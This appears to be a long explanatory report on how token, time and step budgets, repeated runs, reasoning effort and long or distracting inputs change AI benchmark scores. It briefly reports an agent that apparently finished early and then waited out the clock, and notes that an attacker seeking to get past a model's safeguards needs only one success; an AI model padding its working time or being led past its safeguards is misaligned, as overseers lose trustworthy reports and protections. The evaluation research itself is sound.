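A small increase in a step limit can allow a much larger increase in tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) estimated the token equivalents of the usual step limits on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming problems. A limit of 50 steps came to about 473,000 tokens, and one of 250 steps to about 16 million. Five times as many steps meant 34 times as many tokens, probably because the total includes everything the model rereads at each step, and the record of the run keeps growing.

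Readers often can't make such conversions, because they don't know what the limits were. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 publications that report scores on the benchmarks they studied. Of these, 69% did not report a token limit, 77% did not report a time limit, and 93% did not report a step limit. Some evaluations may have had no limit, but readers can't tell which ones.

### Agents ahead at two hours and behind at 32

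Whether AI systems or human experts scored higher on RE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark of AI research problems, depended on the time allowed. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* reports that the best AI systems scored four times as high as the human experts with a budget of two hours, but the humans scored twice as high as the AI systems with 32 hours.

A tester who used only the two-hour budget would have reported that agents were far better than experts at AI research, while one who used only the 32-hour budget would have reported that they were half as good. Both scores would have been accurate, but neither would have shown the important difference, that people made much better use of extra hours than the agents of 2024 did.

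AISI describes a similar weakness in older models on cyber tasks. Many of them stopped improving early in a run because they lost track of what they had done, couldn't recover from mistakes or planned badly, so a larger budget mostly added expense without improving results. AISI dates the change to November 2025, and models released since then can make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allow. On MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would have taken an engineer weeks. A tester who relied on the 32-hour result from 2024 would now underestimate agents on long jobs.

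Extra time doesn't always help newer agents, though. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three recent agents to work on 222 tasks for set periods, the longest typically 16 times the shortest. Scores were the same at the shortest and longest periods for nearly two thirds of the tasks, and rose for only about a quarter. Some of these tasks were exam questions, and an agent that already knows the answer has no use for another 15 minutes.

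Evaluation designers can use several time limits instead of choosing one. *TML-Bench* (2026) tests agents on data science problems with limits of 4, 10 and 20 minutes, on the grounds that producing a quick first solution and improving it step by step are different capabilities.

### Results at larger token budgets

In AISI's cyber tests, success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model whose success rate might rise from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, which is about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings. On the same trend, gaining another 5.4 points would require 100 million tokens. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

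The budget also affects time horizons. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increases the best models' 80% horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because AISI gives 12 hours as the length of the longest task in its suite. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did, so progress looks faster at large budgets. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens, enough to cut a doubling time of five months to about three.

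A fixed token budget is most limiting on long tasks. AISI compared the human time for 289 software and cyber tasks with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each one, and found that the tokens grew roughly in proportion to the human time. If a one-hour task takes 2 million tokens, a 40-hour task would take about 80 million, so a limit of 50 million would stop the agent before it finished. The relationship is only approximate, because AISI's own round figures (millions of tokens for an hour's work and billions for a week's) rise more steeply than the curve it fitted. In AISI's simulated attack on a company's network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model completed the task with a budget below 30 million tokens.

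Cyber tasks could be unusual, so McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, gave six models much larger budgets on five benchmarks from other fields:

| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Raised limit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
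| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems, and the gains varied a lot between models. Models could also submit more than one answer, so some of the improvement came from repeated tries rather than longer work.

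Software agents can benefit from extra tokens, even though the gains on the two software benchmarks were small. The usual limits on those benchmarks, as converted, were already large. When AISI instead raised the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens, performance on the same two benchmarks rose by about 25%. On HealthBench, making the budget 600 times larger barely improved performance. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying out an attack. A model giving medical advice has no such test to run. The explanation seems plausible, although McFadyen and colleagues note that a different setup might have produced larger gains.

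### Interpreting a failure at a small budget

When a run hits its limit, the tester can't tell whether the agent needed more than the limit or couldn't do the task at all. METR had the same problem with human baseliners who gave up. AISI deals with it by treating the limit as the point where observation stopped.

It also helps to look at why each run ended. In one version of McFadyen and colleagues' experiment, models learned after each submission whether it was correct. On Terminal-Bench, 39% of the failed runs ended because the model ran out of tokens, even with a limit of 10 million. On SWE-Bench Pro, only about 1% did, and the rest ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same wrong answer. Repeating a wrong answer is better evidence of inability than running out of tokens, at least with that setup. METR also checks after its own runs whether the model had enough tokens.

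Such underestimates matter most in tests of dangerous abilities, since a well-funded attacker doesn't have to accept the tester's limit. But testers can't raise budgets forever, so Irregular proposes a measure to help them decide where to stop. Cost per success is the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeed. Suppose 100 runs at $2 each produce 2 successes, 100 runs at $10 each produce 20, and 100 runs at $50 each produce 25. The cost per success is $100, $50 and $200, respectively. The $10 runs are the best value, and they indicate what an attacker on a budget might do. But someone worried about a rich attacker also needs to know which tasks only the $50 runs solved, and testing at $10 would miss those.

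AISI still publishes some horizons with the limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without it, the newest models succeed on so many tasks that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The limit keeps the old tasks hard enough to tell models apart, so these horizons are useful for comparing models, but they underestimate what the models can do.

### Action limits in StarCraft and session limits in mathematics

Sometimes a designer imposes a human limit on purpose. In 2019, the AI company DeepMind built AlphaStar, a system that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. Players command whole armies in real time, so fast and accurate clicking can win battles regardless of strategy. An early version of AlphaStar beat top professionals, and many observers attributed its wins to superhuman speed and accuracy. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, AI Impacts judges this explanation mostly correct.

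For the next version, DeepMind (2019) restricted AlphaStar's view of the map to what a human player's camera shows and tightened the limit on its actions, in consultation with the professional player Dario Wünsch. The limit was 22 distinct actions every five seconds, according to DVHardware, or 264 a minute. The paper *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* explains that the game's designers had human physical limits in mind, so removing those limits changes the nature of the game. Under these restrictions, AlphaStar still reached the game's top league, which is much better evidence of strategic skill than its earlier wins.

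The restrictions didn't make the contest perfectly even. AI Impacts argues that accuracy, camera control and the share of actions spent on combat matter too, not just the number of actions per minute. A person who makes 264 clicks a minute wastes some of them, so a machine that never misses gets more done with the same number.

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, has two 4.5-hour sessions with three problems each. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records that Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points at the 2025 contest, enough for a gold medal, while working in ordinary language within the 4.5-hour limit. The best AI result a year earlier was 28 points, a silver.

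DeepMind limited AlphaStar's actions to remove an advantage that had little to do with strategy. The olympiad time limit, by contrast, requires the system to be fast enough to finish when the pupils do, so that its makers can claim a result on the contestants' own terms. The limit is rather arbitrary as a measure of mathematical ability, since a correct proof would be just as correct if it took five hours. The four-and-a-half-hour limit also doesn't restrict the number of computers. A company that ran 1,000 copies of a model for one session would use 4,500 hours of computing, or more than six months of continuous work by a single copy.

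### Agents' sense of elapsed time

A time limit also presumes that test-takers know roughly how much time is left and can pace themselves. Exam halls have clocks, and most people have some sense of how long they have been writing. A language model has only the text in its context, which may not include the time.

Garikaparthi asked four models to predict how long they would take on 68 short tasks. GPT-5's estimates were typically six times too long, often minutes for work that took seconds, as one would expect from a model that learned about durations from human writing. It also ranked tasks poorly, identifying the longer task in only 2 of 11 pairs where the harder-sounding one finished sooner. Estimates made after the work was done were no better, and GPT-4o reported "30 seconds" for jobs that had run for ten minutes.

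An AI that keeps track of time poorly can seem to lack some other skill. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), pairs of AI agents had four to six minutes to negotiate a job offer, and each message used up the time it would take to say aloud. When two copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest learned the limit only at the start, they reached a deal in 4% of negotiations. When they also saw the remaining seconds at every turn, they reached one in 32%. When the limit was five to nine turns instead of a number of minutes, they reached one in 98% to 100%. A tester who had used only the first version might have concluded that the model couldn't negotiate.

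The turn limit did make the task easier in another way, because message length no longer counted. A reminder to act urgently, with no number in it, worked better than the countdown. Telling GPT-5.1-chat-latest to keep track of time raised its success rate from 2% to 36%, but the same instruction slightly lowered GPT-5-mini's. Sehgal and colleagues did not test people, so we don't know how well people would do if they heard the deadline once and had no watch.

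Countdowns can also backfire. Bercovich reports that Terminal-Bench's designers tried telling agents when they had ten minutes left, and then five. He had expected this to help, but the agents began to "freak out towards the end" and did irrational things. He gives no figures. The result may differ from that in the negotiations because a negotiator who is short of time can accept the offer on the table, whereas an agent halfway through a programming task has to decide what to abandon.

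The newest agents vary widely in how closely they keep to a requested working time. In Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's study, where every agent could check a clock, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 did so in 4%. When asked to work 16 times as long on the same task, Astra worked about 12 times as long and Fable less than twice as long. Fable mostly worked until it had what it treated as a finished answer. The gap remained when each model ran with the other's software, so it comes mainly from the models.

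Agents that used all their time weren't always working. In 14 of 158 Astra runs whose records could be classified, the agent appeared to finish and then issued a command to wait until the time was up. But stopping early could lower the score. On one computer task, Fable stopped at 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and reached 100% when asked to work for an hour. If an agent stops long before a generous limit, the tester can't assume its score is the best it could have achieved in the time allowed.

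## What does one attempt show when an AI can make thousands?

A candidate usually sits an exam once. A second sitting would take everyone another day, and its result would measure something different because the candidate would remember the questions. Examiners therefore accept one attempt as a fair sample of what a person can do.

An AI system can attempt the same task a thousand times in parallel, with no memory shared between runs. With many models, the user can also choose how long the model reasons before answering. A tester who runs each task once at one setting therefore sees only a little of what the system can do in use. The other runs would add less if they closely resembled the first.

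### From one run to a thousand

Suppose an agent succeeds in any one run with probability $p$, and the runs are independent. All $k$ runs fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success, usually called pass@k, is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.1$ and ten runs, this gives 65%.

In practice, $p$ is usually an average over many tasks. An agent that averages 10% might have a 10% chance on every task, or it might always solve the same tenth of the tasks and never solve the rest. Given ten runs per task, the agent would solve about 65% of the tasks in the first case but still only 10% in the second.

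Most agents fall in between, and statisticians often describe them with a beta-binomial model. Each task has its own chance of success, drawn from a beta distribution, and runs on that task are independent given that chance. The runs look correlated to a tester who knows only the average. The correlation is 0 if every task has the same chance of success, and 1 if the agent always passes some tasks and always fails the others.

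With an average success rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.5 between runs, the chance of success on the $n$th run after $n-1$ failures is $0.1/n$. This chance falls from 10% on the first run to 5% on the second and 1% on the tenth, because each failure makes it more likely that the agent can't do the task. The chance that all ten runs fail is $0.90 \times 0.95 \times 0.967 \times \dots \times 0.99$, or 74%, so the chance of at least one success is 26%.

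| Runs per task | At least one success, independent runs | At least one success, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 26% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 41% |
| 1,000 | virtually 100% | 53% |

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found this pattern in real results on mathematics problems. The simple formula held for each problem, but the average success rate across problems rose far more slowly because the chance of success was tiny on some problems.

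Correlation between runs raises the chance that all of them succeed, which is $p^k$ if they are independent. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time passes three independent runs in a row 42% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, it would do so 60% of the time. Correlation makes retrying less useful, but it also makes an agent that has done a task once more likely to do it again.

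### Evidence that runs correlate

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. One agent, based on an open model called DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the problems in an average run. If every problem had been equally hard for it, five runs would have solved 88% of the problems at least once and 0.5% every time. In fact, the agent solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% every time. A beta-binomial model with a correlation of about 0.6 between runs on the same problem gives similar figures, 54% and 17%.

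METR's data support the same conclusion. Nguyen and Fithian grouped the repeated runs by AI system and task, and found that 83% of these sets were unanimous, meaning that every run succeeded or every run failed. If the chance of success depended only on how long a task takes humans, and the runs were independent, about 60% of the sets would have been unanimous. Similarly, among tasks near its time horizon, GPT-5 always solved a third, never solved a third, and sometimes solved the rest.

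*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured the correlation by running agents up to 64 times per question. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and from 0.63 to 0.77 for GPT-5 with web search, so the 0.5 in the table is realistic. The correlation depends on the test as well as the agent, since a test that mixes very easy and very hard tasks will produce a higher correlation than one whose tasks are all about equally hard.

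This may explain a result that seems to conflict with METR's. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times per task on two benchmarks. Their consistency score is 1 for a task that an agent always passes or fails, and 0 for one that it passes half the time. Consistency was low for all the models and improved little as accuracy rose. METR's tasks range from seconds to more than a day, so many are too easy or too hard to give mixed results for any one agent.

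Newer agents also differ in how consistent they are across attempts. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that, under the same conditions, results varied between repeats on 18% of tasks for one OpenAI model and 46% for one Anthropic model. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on data analysis, GPT-6 Astra made three attempts at each case. When the right decision was to stop, its attempts at a case either all succeeded or all failed, so retrying did not help.

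### How much one run per task can show

A benchmark score from one run per task depends partly on chance. When Bjarnason and colleagues repeated the whole benchmark ten times for each setup, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A new model's two-point lead over the old one may therefore be due to chance.

Setting a model's temperature to zero didn't stop its scores from varying. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, and at zero the model should always choose the most likely one. But the computation isn't exactly reproducible, and a tiny early difference can lead an agent to take different steps. The setting also made the agent perform worse in one setup, where DeepSWE-preview's average score fell from 31.4% to 20.4%.

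Repeating runs helps less than one might expect. When runs on a task correlate at $\rho$, $k$ runs carry as much information about the average success rate as

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

runs on different tasks. METR makes six runs per task, which at a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7. Mustahsan and colleagues therefore advise testers with a fixed budget to add tasks before adding runs. But that advice is for estimating an average. Finding out whether an agent can be trusted with one particular task still takes repeated runs of that task. On *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which uses ordinary business software, two models had the same best score of 0.80 on an expenses task, but only one of them could reproduce it.

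One genuine success shows that an agent can do a task at least sometimes, but one failure shows very little. If the chance of success is 1%, ten runs will all fail about 90% of the time, yet a thousand independent attempts will almost certainly include a success. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out that this matters for companies whose models serve hundreds of millions of people, since a harmful response that almost never appears in testing may appear regularly in use. They estimate such rare outcomes by fitting a beta-binomial model to a small number of runs, and they use most of those runs on the hardest tasks, which largely determine the results of many attempts.

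Even a long series of failures can come from a flaw in the task rather than a limit of the model. Anthropic's guide advises that when a leading model fails a task in all 100 runs, the task is usually broken.

### When one success is enough

The success rate of a single run matters most for an agent that acts without supervision, because its first mistake may already have done harm. A customer who receives the wrong refund gains nothing from nine other runs that would have got it right. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of its tasks can be a useful assistant, since a person reviews its work, but unacceptable when it acts on its own. If the user needs the same result every day, the chance that every run succeeds is the better measure.

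Success in at least one run is the right measure when someone can easily check the answers and discard the bad ones. A mathematician with a proof checker needs only one correct proof. An attacker who wants a model to ignore its safeguards also needs only one success, and can usually recognise it.

*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reported that an open model solved 15.9% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite with one sample per problem and 56% with 250, when the best single-attempt result was 43%. But the 56% figure counts a problem as solved if any sample is correct, so achieving it in practice requires a way to identify the correct sample. Where no automatic check existed, common selection methods such as majority voting stopped improving after several hundred samples.

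An imperfect check puts a ceiling on what more runs can achieve. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the ceiling for a user who submits one of the accepted answers at random. If the check accepts every right answer and a fraction $f$ of wrong ones, then after unlimited independent runs the submitted answer is right with probability

$$\frac{p}{p+f(1-p)}$$

Suppose a check wrongly accepts one bad answer in ten. If the agent is right 10% of the time, at most 53% of the accepted answers will be right, however many attempts it makes. If it is right 1% of the time, the limit is 9%. Repeated attempts are most tempting on hard tasks, which also need the best checks. In Iyengar's data on competition mathematics, an older Llama model eventually produced a right answer to 98% of the problems, but a majority vote chose the right answer on only about 43%. Asking other models to judge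 the answers helps less than it might, because they often accept the same mistakes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan found in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) that when wrong answers are penalized, the best number of attempts is often below ten.

Automated software tests are imperfect in this way. In March 2026, METR reported that maintainers of the programs in SWE-bench Verified would reject about half of the code changes that passed the benchmark's tests.

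Having a person check each answer raises the limit on what repeated attempts can achieve, but it costs more. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time at $2 a run needs ten independent runs per success on average, which cost $20 if a program does the checking. If an engineer paid $100 an hour spends half an hour checking each answer, each run costs $52 and each success costs $520 on average. That is more than the $300 an engineer would charge to do the whole job in three hours. With the same checking, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time would cost $65 per success, so when checking is expensive, most of the gain comes from a higher success rate per run.

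### Reasoning effort

Exam designers also assume that human candidates try about as hard as they can. A model's effort is often a setting, and at a higher setting the model writes more reasoning tokens before it answers or acts, which takes longer and costs more. Rabanser and colleagues list GPT-5.2 twice in their results, once as "medium", and treat the two as separate models, which is sensible because their scores can differ as two candidates' scores would. Rabanser and colleagues also found that models that reason before answering were generally more reliable than those that don't, although reliability improved less than accuracy.

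A user with a fixed budget can buy one high-effort run or several low-effort ones. Suppose a high-effort run costs $10 and succeeds 40% of the time, a low-effort run costs $2 and succeeds 15% of the time, and checking is free and perfect. If the runs are independent, five low-effort runs have a 56% chance of at least one success, which is better than one high-effort run. If the correlation between runs is 0.5, that chance falls to 30%, and the high-effort run is better. A tester who knows only the single-run success rates therefore can't tell which option to recommend without measuring the correlation.

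The difference between more effort and more attempts is also less clear than the settings suggest. David Rein of METR says in an interview on episode 47 of the AXRP podcast (2026) that in many setups the model proposes several actions at each step, reviews them and picks the best. A single run by such an agent therefore contains dozens of small retries.

### A thousand one-hour problems

METR designed its time horizon to exclude most of what an AI system gains from running many copies. METR requires a task to be one coherent piece of work, so a thousand one-hour problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The horizon is meant to measure what a METR author calls "serial human labor". Rein adds that it aims to measure something like the number of actions a task requires, rather than the expertise.

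The rule is reasonable for that purpose. Without it, a tester could produce almost any horizon by combining separate problems into one task. An agent that gets 99.9% of one-hour problems right would get a thousand of them all right 37% of the time, and at least 990 right almost every time. Depending on the pass mark, the tester could report that the agent passed or failed a task equal to six months of full-time work. Neither result would show whether the agent can sustain a single piece of work for a week.

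But the rule excludes the kind of work in which AI systems differ most from people. A thousand people could solve a thousand problems in an hour, but somebody would have to find, hire and coordinate them, whereas running a thousand copies of a model mostly requires money and enough computers.

An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would solve about 500 of a thousand separate one-hour problems if it ran once on each. If a program can check the answers, the agent can try each problem up to ten times, stopping at its first success. It would then solve about 820 problems in about 3,500 runs, assuming that runs on the same problem correlate at 0.5. Those 820 problems would take one person nearly five months, but the agent's horizon would still be one hour.

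Real work of this kind includes searching every file of a large program for security flaws, or trying thousands of variations on an algorithm. It rarely divides into independent parts as easily as a list of mathematics problems does. A flaw may arise only from how two files interact, and a program with 1,000 files has 499,500 pairs. Somebody also has to combine the results and remove duplicates.

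This omission matters more the further large projects can be divided. It matters a great deal if Cotra is right that long software projects mostly consist of shorter pieces. To find out, a tester would have to give a group of agents the whole project and count the work of dividing it, checking the pieces and putting them back together.

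## Do length, distraction and presentation affect AI systems as they affect people?

Exam designers keep sessions to a few hours and set the questions out clearly because candidates tire, skim and forget what they read earlier. They worry less about an irrelevant sentence, which most candidates can ignore. Language models don't tire, but they can lose accuracy when their input is longer or includes irrelevant material. A layout that suits people can therefore make a model look less capable than it is, or more.

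### Fatigue in people and long runs in models

People who watch for rare, brief signals miss more of them as time passes, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace its study to Mackworth's laboratory experiments of 1948. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* reports that the decrement typically appears within 20 to 35 minutes, with half of the decline in the first 15. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) acknowledges that the cause of the decrement is still disputed after more than 75 years of research.

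Some of the decline may be caution rather than lost ability, a possibility that *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* discusses. Psychologists separate the two by comparing the share of signals a person reports, $H$, with the share of non-signals the person reports by mistake, $F$:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $z$ converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve, and $d'$ measures how well the person tells signals from non-signals. Someone who reports 84% of signals and 16% of non-signals has a $d'$ of about 2. If these rates later fall to 69% and 7%, $d'$ is still about 2. The person now misses nearly twice as many signals, but only because they are more reluctant to report one. A human baseline that counted only detected signals would show this as a loss of ability.

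The evidence from exams is more mixed. Candidates typically guess more and answer less accurately on later questions, according to *The Onset of Rapid-Guessing Behavior Over the Course of Testing Time*. But in *Investigating the Effects of Exam Length on Performance and Cognitive Fatigue*, university students who spent about two hours on 100-question exams did no worse on the second half, and on one exam they improved from 74% to 79%.

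A tester can put each question to an AI model in a separate run, so the model is in the same state for the thousandth question as for the first. This can make the model look better than people. Suppose people score 90% at the start of a long session and decline steadily to 80%, for an average of 85%. A model that scores 87% beats that average but falls short of the 90% the same people score when fresh.

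If the tester puts all the questions in one run, the model's input grows with every question and answer. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026) uses "fatigue" to mean a gradual decline within a single run, in which the model attends less to its instructions and follows them less well. This only loosely resembles human fatigue, because a tired person needs rest, whereas a tester can start a new run with a short input.

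### Does length alone lower accuracy?

Research from 2023 and 2024 found that models often missed facts in the middle of a long input (the "lost in the middle" effect) and that irrelevant text could impair their reasoning. Neither finding shows whether length itself matters, because longer inputs usually also contain more distractions and make the facts harder to find.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to separate these causes. They put the facts of a problem at the start of the input and the question at the end, with up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays in between. In a separate test, they asked the models to recite the facts and the question word for word. Llama-3.1-8B recited both perfectly for 970 of 1,000 problems from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but its accuracy on the exam fell by 24.2%. They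 then replaced the essays with blank space, and later hid the filler from the model's attention while keeping the distance between facts and question. Accuracy still fell on every task, by at least 7% at 30,000 tokens.

The larger commercial models mostly held up better. With blank space as filler, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 lost at most four percentage points on MMLU, but a Claude model lost 67.6 points and scored 14.6%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the low score probably means the blank space stopped the model from giving usable answers, not that the model didn't know them.

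*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) disputes that blank space and hidden text are mild controls. The small model Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% on MMLU without filler. When filler extended the input to 4,096 tokens, it scored 57.5% with ordinary neutral text, 53.9% with hidden text, and 36.0% with blank space. Liu points out that hiding text leaves a long gap in the position numbering, which does not occur in training. But Liu did not test visible neutral filler on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens, and Du and colleagues' essays were also visible text. Length may well hurt reasoning, as Liu accepts, even if it hardly affects simple retrieval.

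### Similar and contradictory material

To test retrieval, Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long text and asked for the code. With neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time, even at about 32,000 tokens. When the filler consisted of other sentences about secret codes, its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%.

The explanation lies in how a model divides its attention. The share that goes to the relevant text is

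$$a^* = \frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*} + \sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

where $s^*$ is the relevance score the model gives that text and the $s_j$ are the scores of everything else. If the relevant text scores 10 and a thousand other tokens score 0, the relevant text gets 96% of the attention. Add a single near-copy that also scores 10, and the share drops to 49%. Across the five small models Liu tested, the logarithm of $1/a^*$ explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the models' losses, while the logarithm of length explained at most 8%.

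But most of the damage in Liu's experiment came from sentences that gave the river a different code. At about 32,000 tokens, there were 50 of these on average. Nothing marked the original sentence as the true one, so a person, too, could only have guessed among the codes, and would have been right about 2% of the time. Sentences about the codes of other things did little harm.

*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result. Sentences about a "backup code" left accuracy at 100%. One sentence worded identically to the right one, but with a different number, lowered accuracy by about a third, and two lowered it by about two thirds. Guessing among the identically worded sentences would have lowered it by a half and two thirds, respectively. In both experiments, the models mostly ignored distractors that a careful reader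 could rule out. A tester who counts errors on the contradictory cases as failures of attention will underestimate the models.

Reasoning tasks give less comfortable results. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant or misleading material to 11 existing benchmarks. These are some of the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Added material | Average over 11 benchmarks | AIME mathematics exam | Questions that need several documents |
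|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 87.7 | 84.0 |
| A random document | 70.8 | 81.3 | 81.0 |
| A random chat history | 62.5 | 83.3 | 82.8 |
| Misleading text written for the question | 48.0 | 83.2 | 33.0 |

The model lost only a few points on the mathematics exam, where each problem contains everything needed to solve it. It lost most of its score on questions about documents when the added text resembled the real evidence. The average is a harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to the lowest scores. Lee and colleagues also found that giving models tools such as search raised scores on clean inputs but lowered them on noisy ones, because the agents relied on whatever they retrieved.

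Irrelevant text lowers accuracy more in some models than in others. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) adds irrelevant rules to a four-step deduction. Most of the openly available models it tests stayed accurate with 32 extra rules, and two of them, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Qwen3.5-9B, made no mistakes with 128. DeepSeek-R1 14B fell to 65% accuracy with 64 extra rules, although it was trained for reasoning.

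The order of the material can matter more than the amount. Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, gave five open models several mathematics problems at once and asked for the answer to one. Accuracy fell from 89.5% to 76.3% when they shuffled the sentences within each problem, and to 55.1% when they shuffled sentences across problems. Asking the models to remember three words as a second task made no difference on the mathematics problems.

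Poor presentation affects people too. Gupta and colleagues based their test conditions on cognitive load theory, a psychological framework built on evidence that irrelevant text and bad organisation make people worse at solving problems. But Gupta and colleagues tested only models, so their results can't show whether the same shuffled page would hurt a model's performance more than a person's.

### Long inputs and the models of 2026

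*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. At 512,000 tokens, the commercial models had close to perfect scores on plain retrieval, which means finding facts in the text, so few facts could have been missed because they were in the middle.

The same models did much worse when they had to follow changes through the text. In one task, the model reads a long series of swaps in a game with balls under cups and must say where the balls end up. On this and two similar tasks, the commercial models often did no better than a naive strategy such as guessing. Some models lost up to 80% of their performance on *LEAPS* tasks as the input grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

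Yen and colleagues note that a person with enough time could solve all the tracking tasks perfectly. That seems true of a patient person with a pencil, but someone who only watched the cups would soon lose track. Yen and colleagues told the models not to use code, but an agent allowed to write a short program could track the cups exactly. The scores therefore show a weakness in how models read but underestimate what an agent can do with its usual tools.

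In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, Jain and Velingker (2026) kept the input length fixed and changed only the arrangement. Models had to find a run of words in alphabetical order, either in a list of about 26,000 random strings or in a real document. Jain and Velingker then added eight decoys, each with one pair of words out of order, either scattered through the input or grouped near the answer.

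| Model, at high reasoning effort | Source of words | No decoys | Scattered decoys | Grouped decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Random strings | 97% | 1% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 | Random strings | 62% | 0% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Random strings | 43% | 2% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Real documents | 61% | 49% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | Real documents | 36% | 36% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Real documents | 6% | 11% | 56% |

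Opus 4.6 looked either nearly perfect or incapable depending on where the tester put eight short decoys. This failure occurred only with random strings, and scattered decoys did little harm in real documents.

Many of these failures also occurred because a model reached its limit of 16,000 output tokens. With a limit of 128,000, GPT-5.4 found the answer in 92% of the lists without decoys, up from 62%. Its score then fell to 10% when Jain and Velingker used shorter words, so that 60,000 of them fitted into the same number of tokens. So the amount of checking a task requires is a better guide to its difficulty than the length of the text. A person reading one word per second would need over seven hours to finish the 26,000-word list, and their attention would lapse long before the end.

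Distractors and long chains of changes still had large effects on the models of mid-2026, though they did hardly any worse at plain retrieval. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 are newer than any model in these experiments and may do better.

### Auxiliary demands

Long inputs and decoys are auxiliary demands, which are things a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. The idea comes from research on children. Babies of six to nine months look towards an object when they hear its name, but they would all score zero on a test that required them to say the word.

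In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) tested whether auxiliary task demands hurt weak models more than strong ones, as they hurt younger children more than older ones. They gave 13 open models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the same problems in a more demanding and a less demanding form. For reasoning problems, the more demanding form required the model to write the answer, while the other only required it to assign the right answer a higher probability than the alternatives.

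For grammar, the model either had to answer a question about which of two sentences was more correct or only had to assign the correct one a higher probability. Models from two of the five families did hardly better than chance when answering the question.

Hu and Frank define the demand gap as the difference in log-odds between the two versions:

$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{p_{\text{low}}}{1-p_{\text{low}}} - \ln\frac{p_{\text{high}}}{1-p_{\text{high}}}$$

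where $p_{\text{low}}$ is accuracy with low demands and $p_{\text{high}}$ is accuracy with high demands. Suppose a small model scores 80% and 55%, and a large one 95% and 90%. The gaps are about 1.2 and 0.7. On the demanding version, the large model leads by 35 points, but on the other by only 15. A demanding test can therefore exaggerate how much ability a model gains as it grows.

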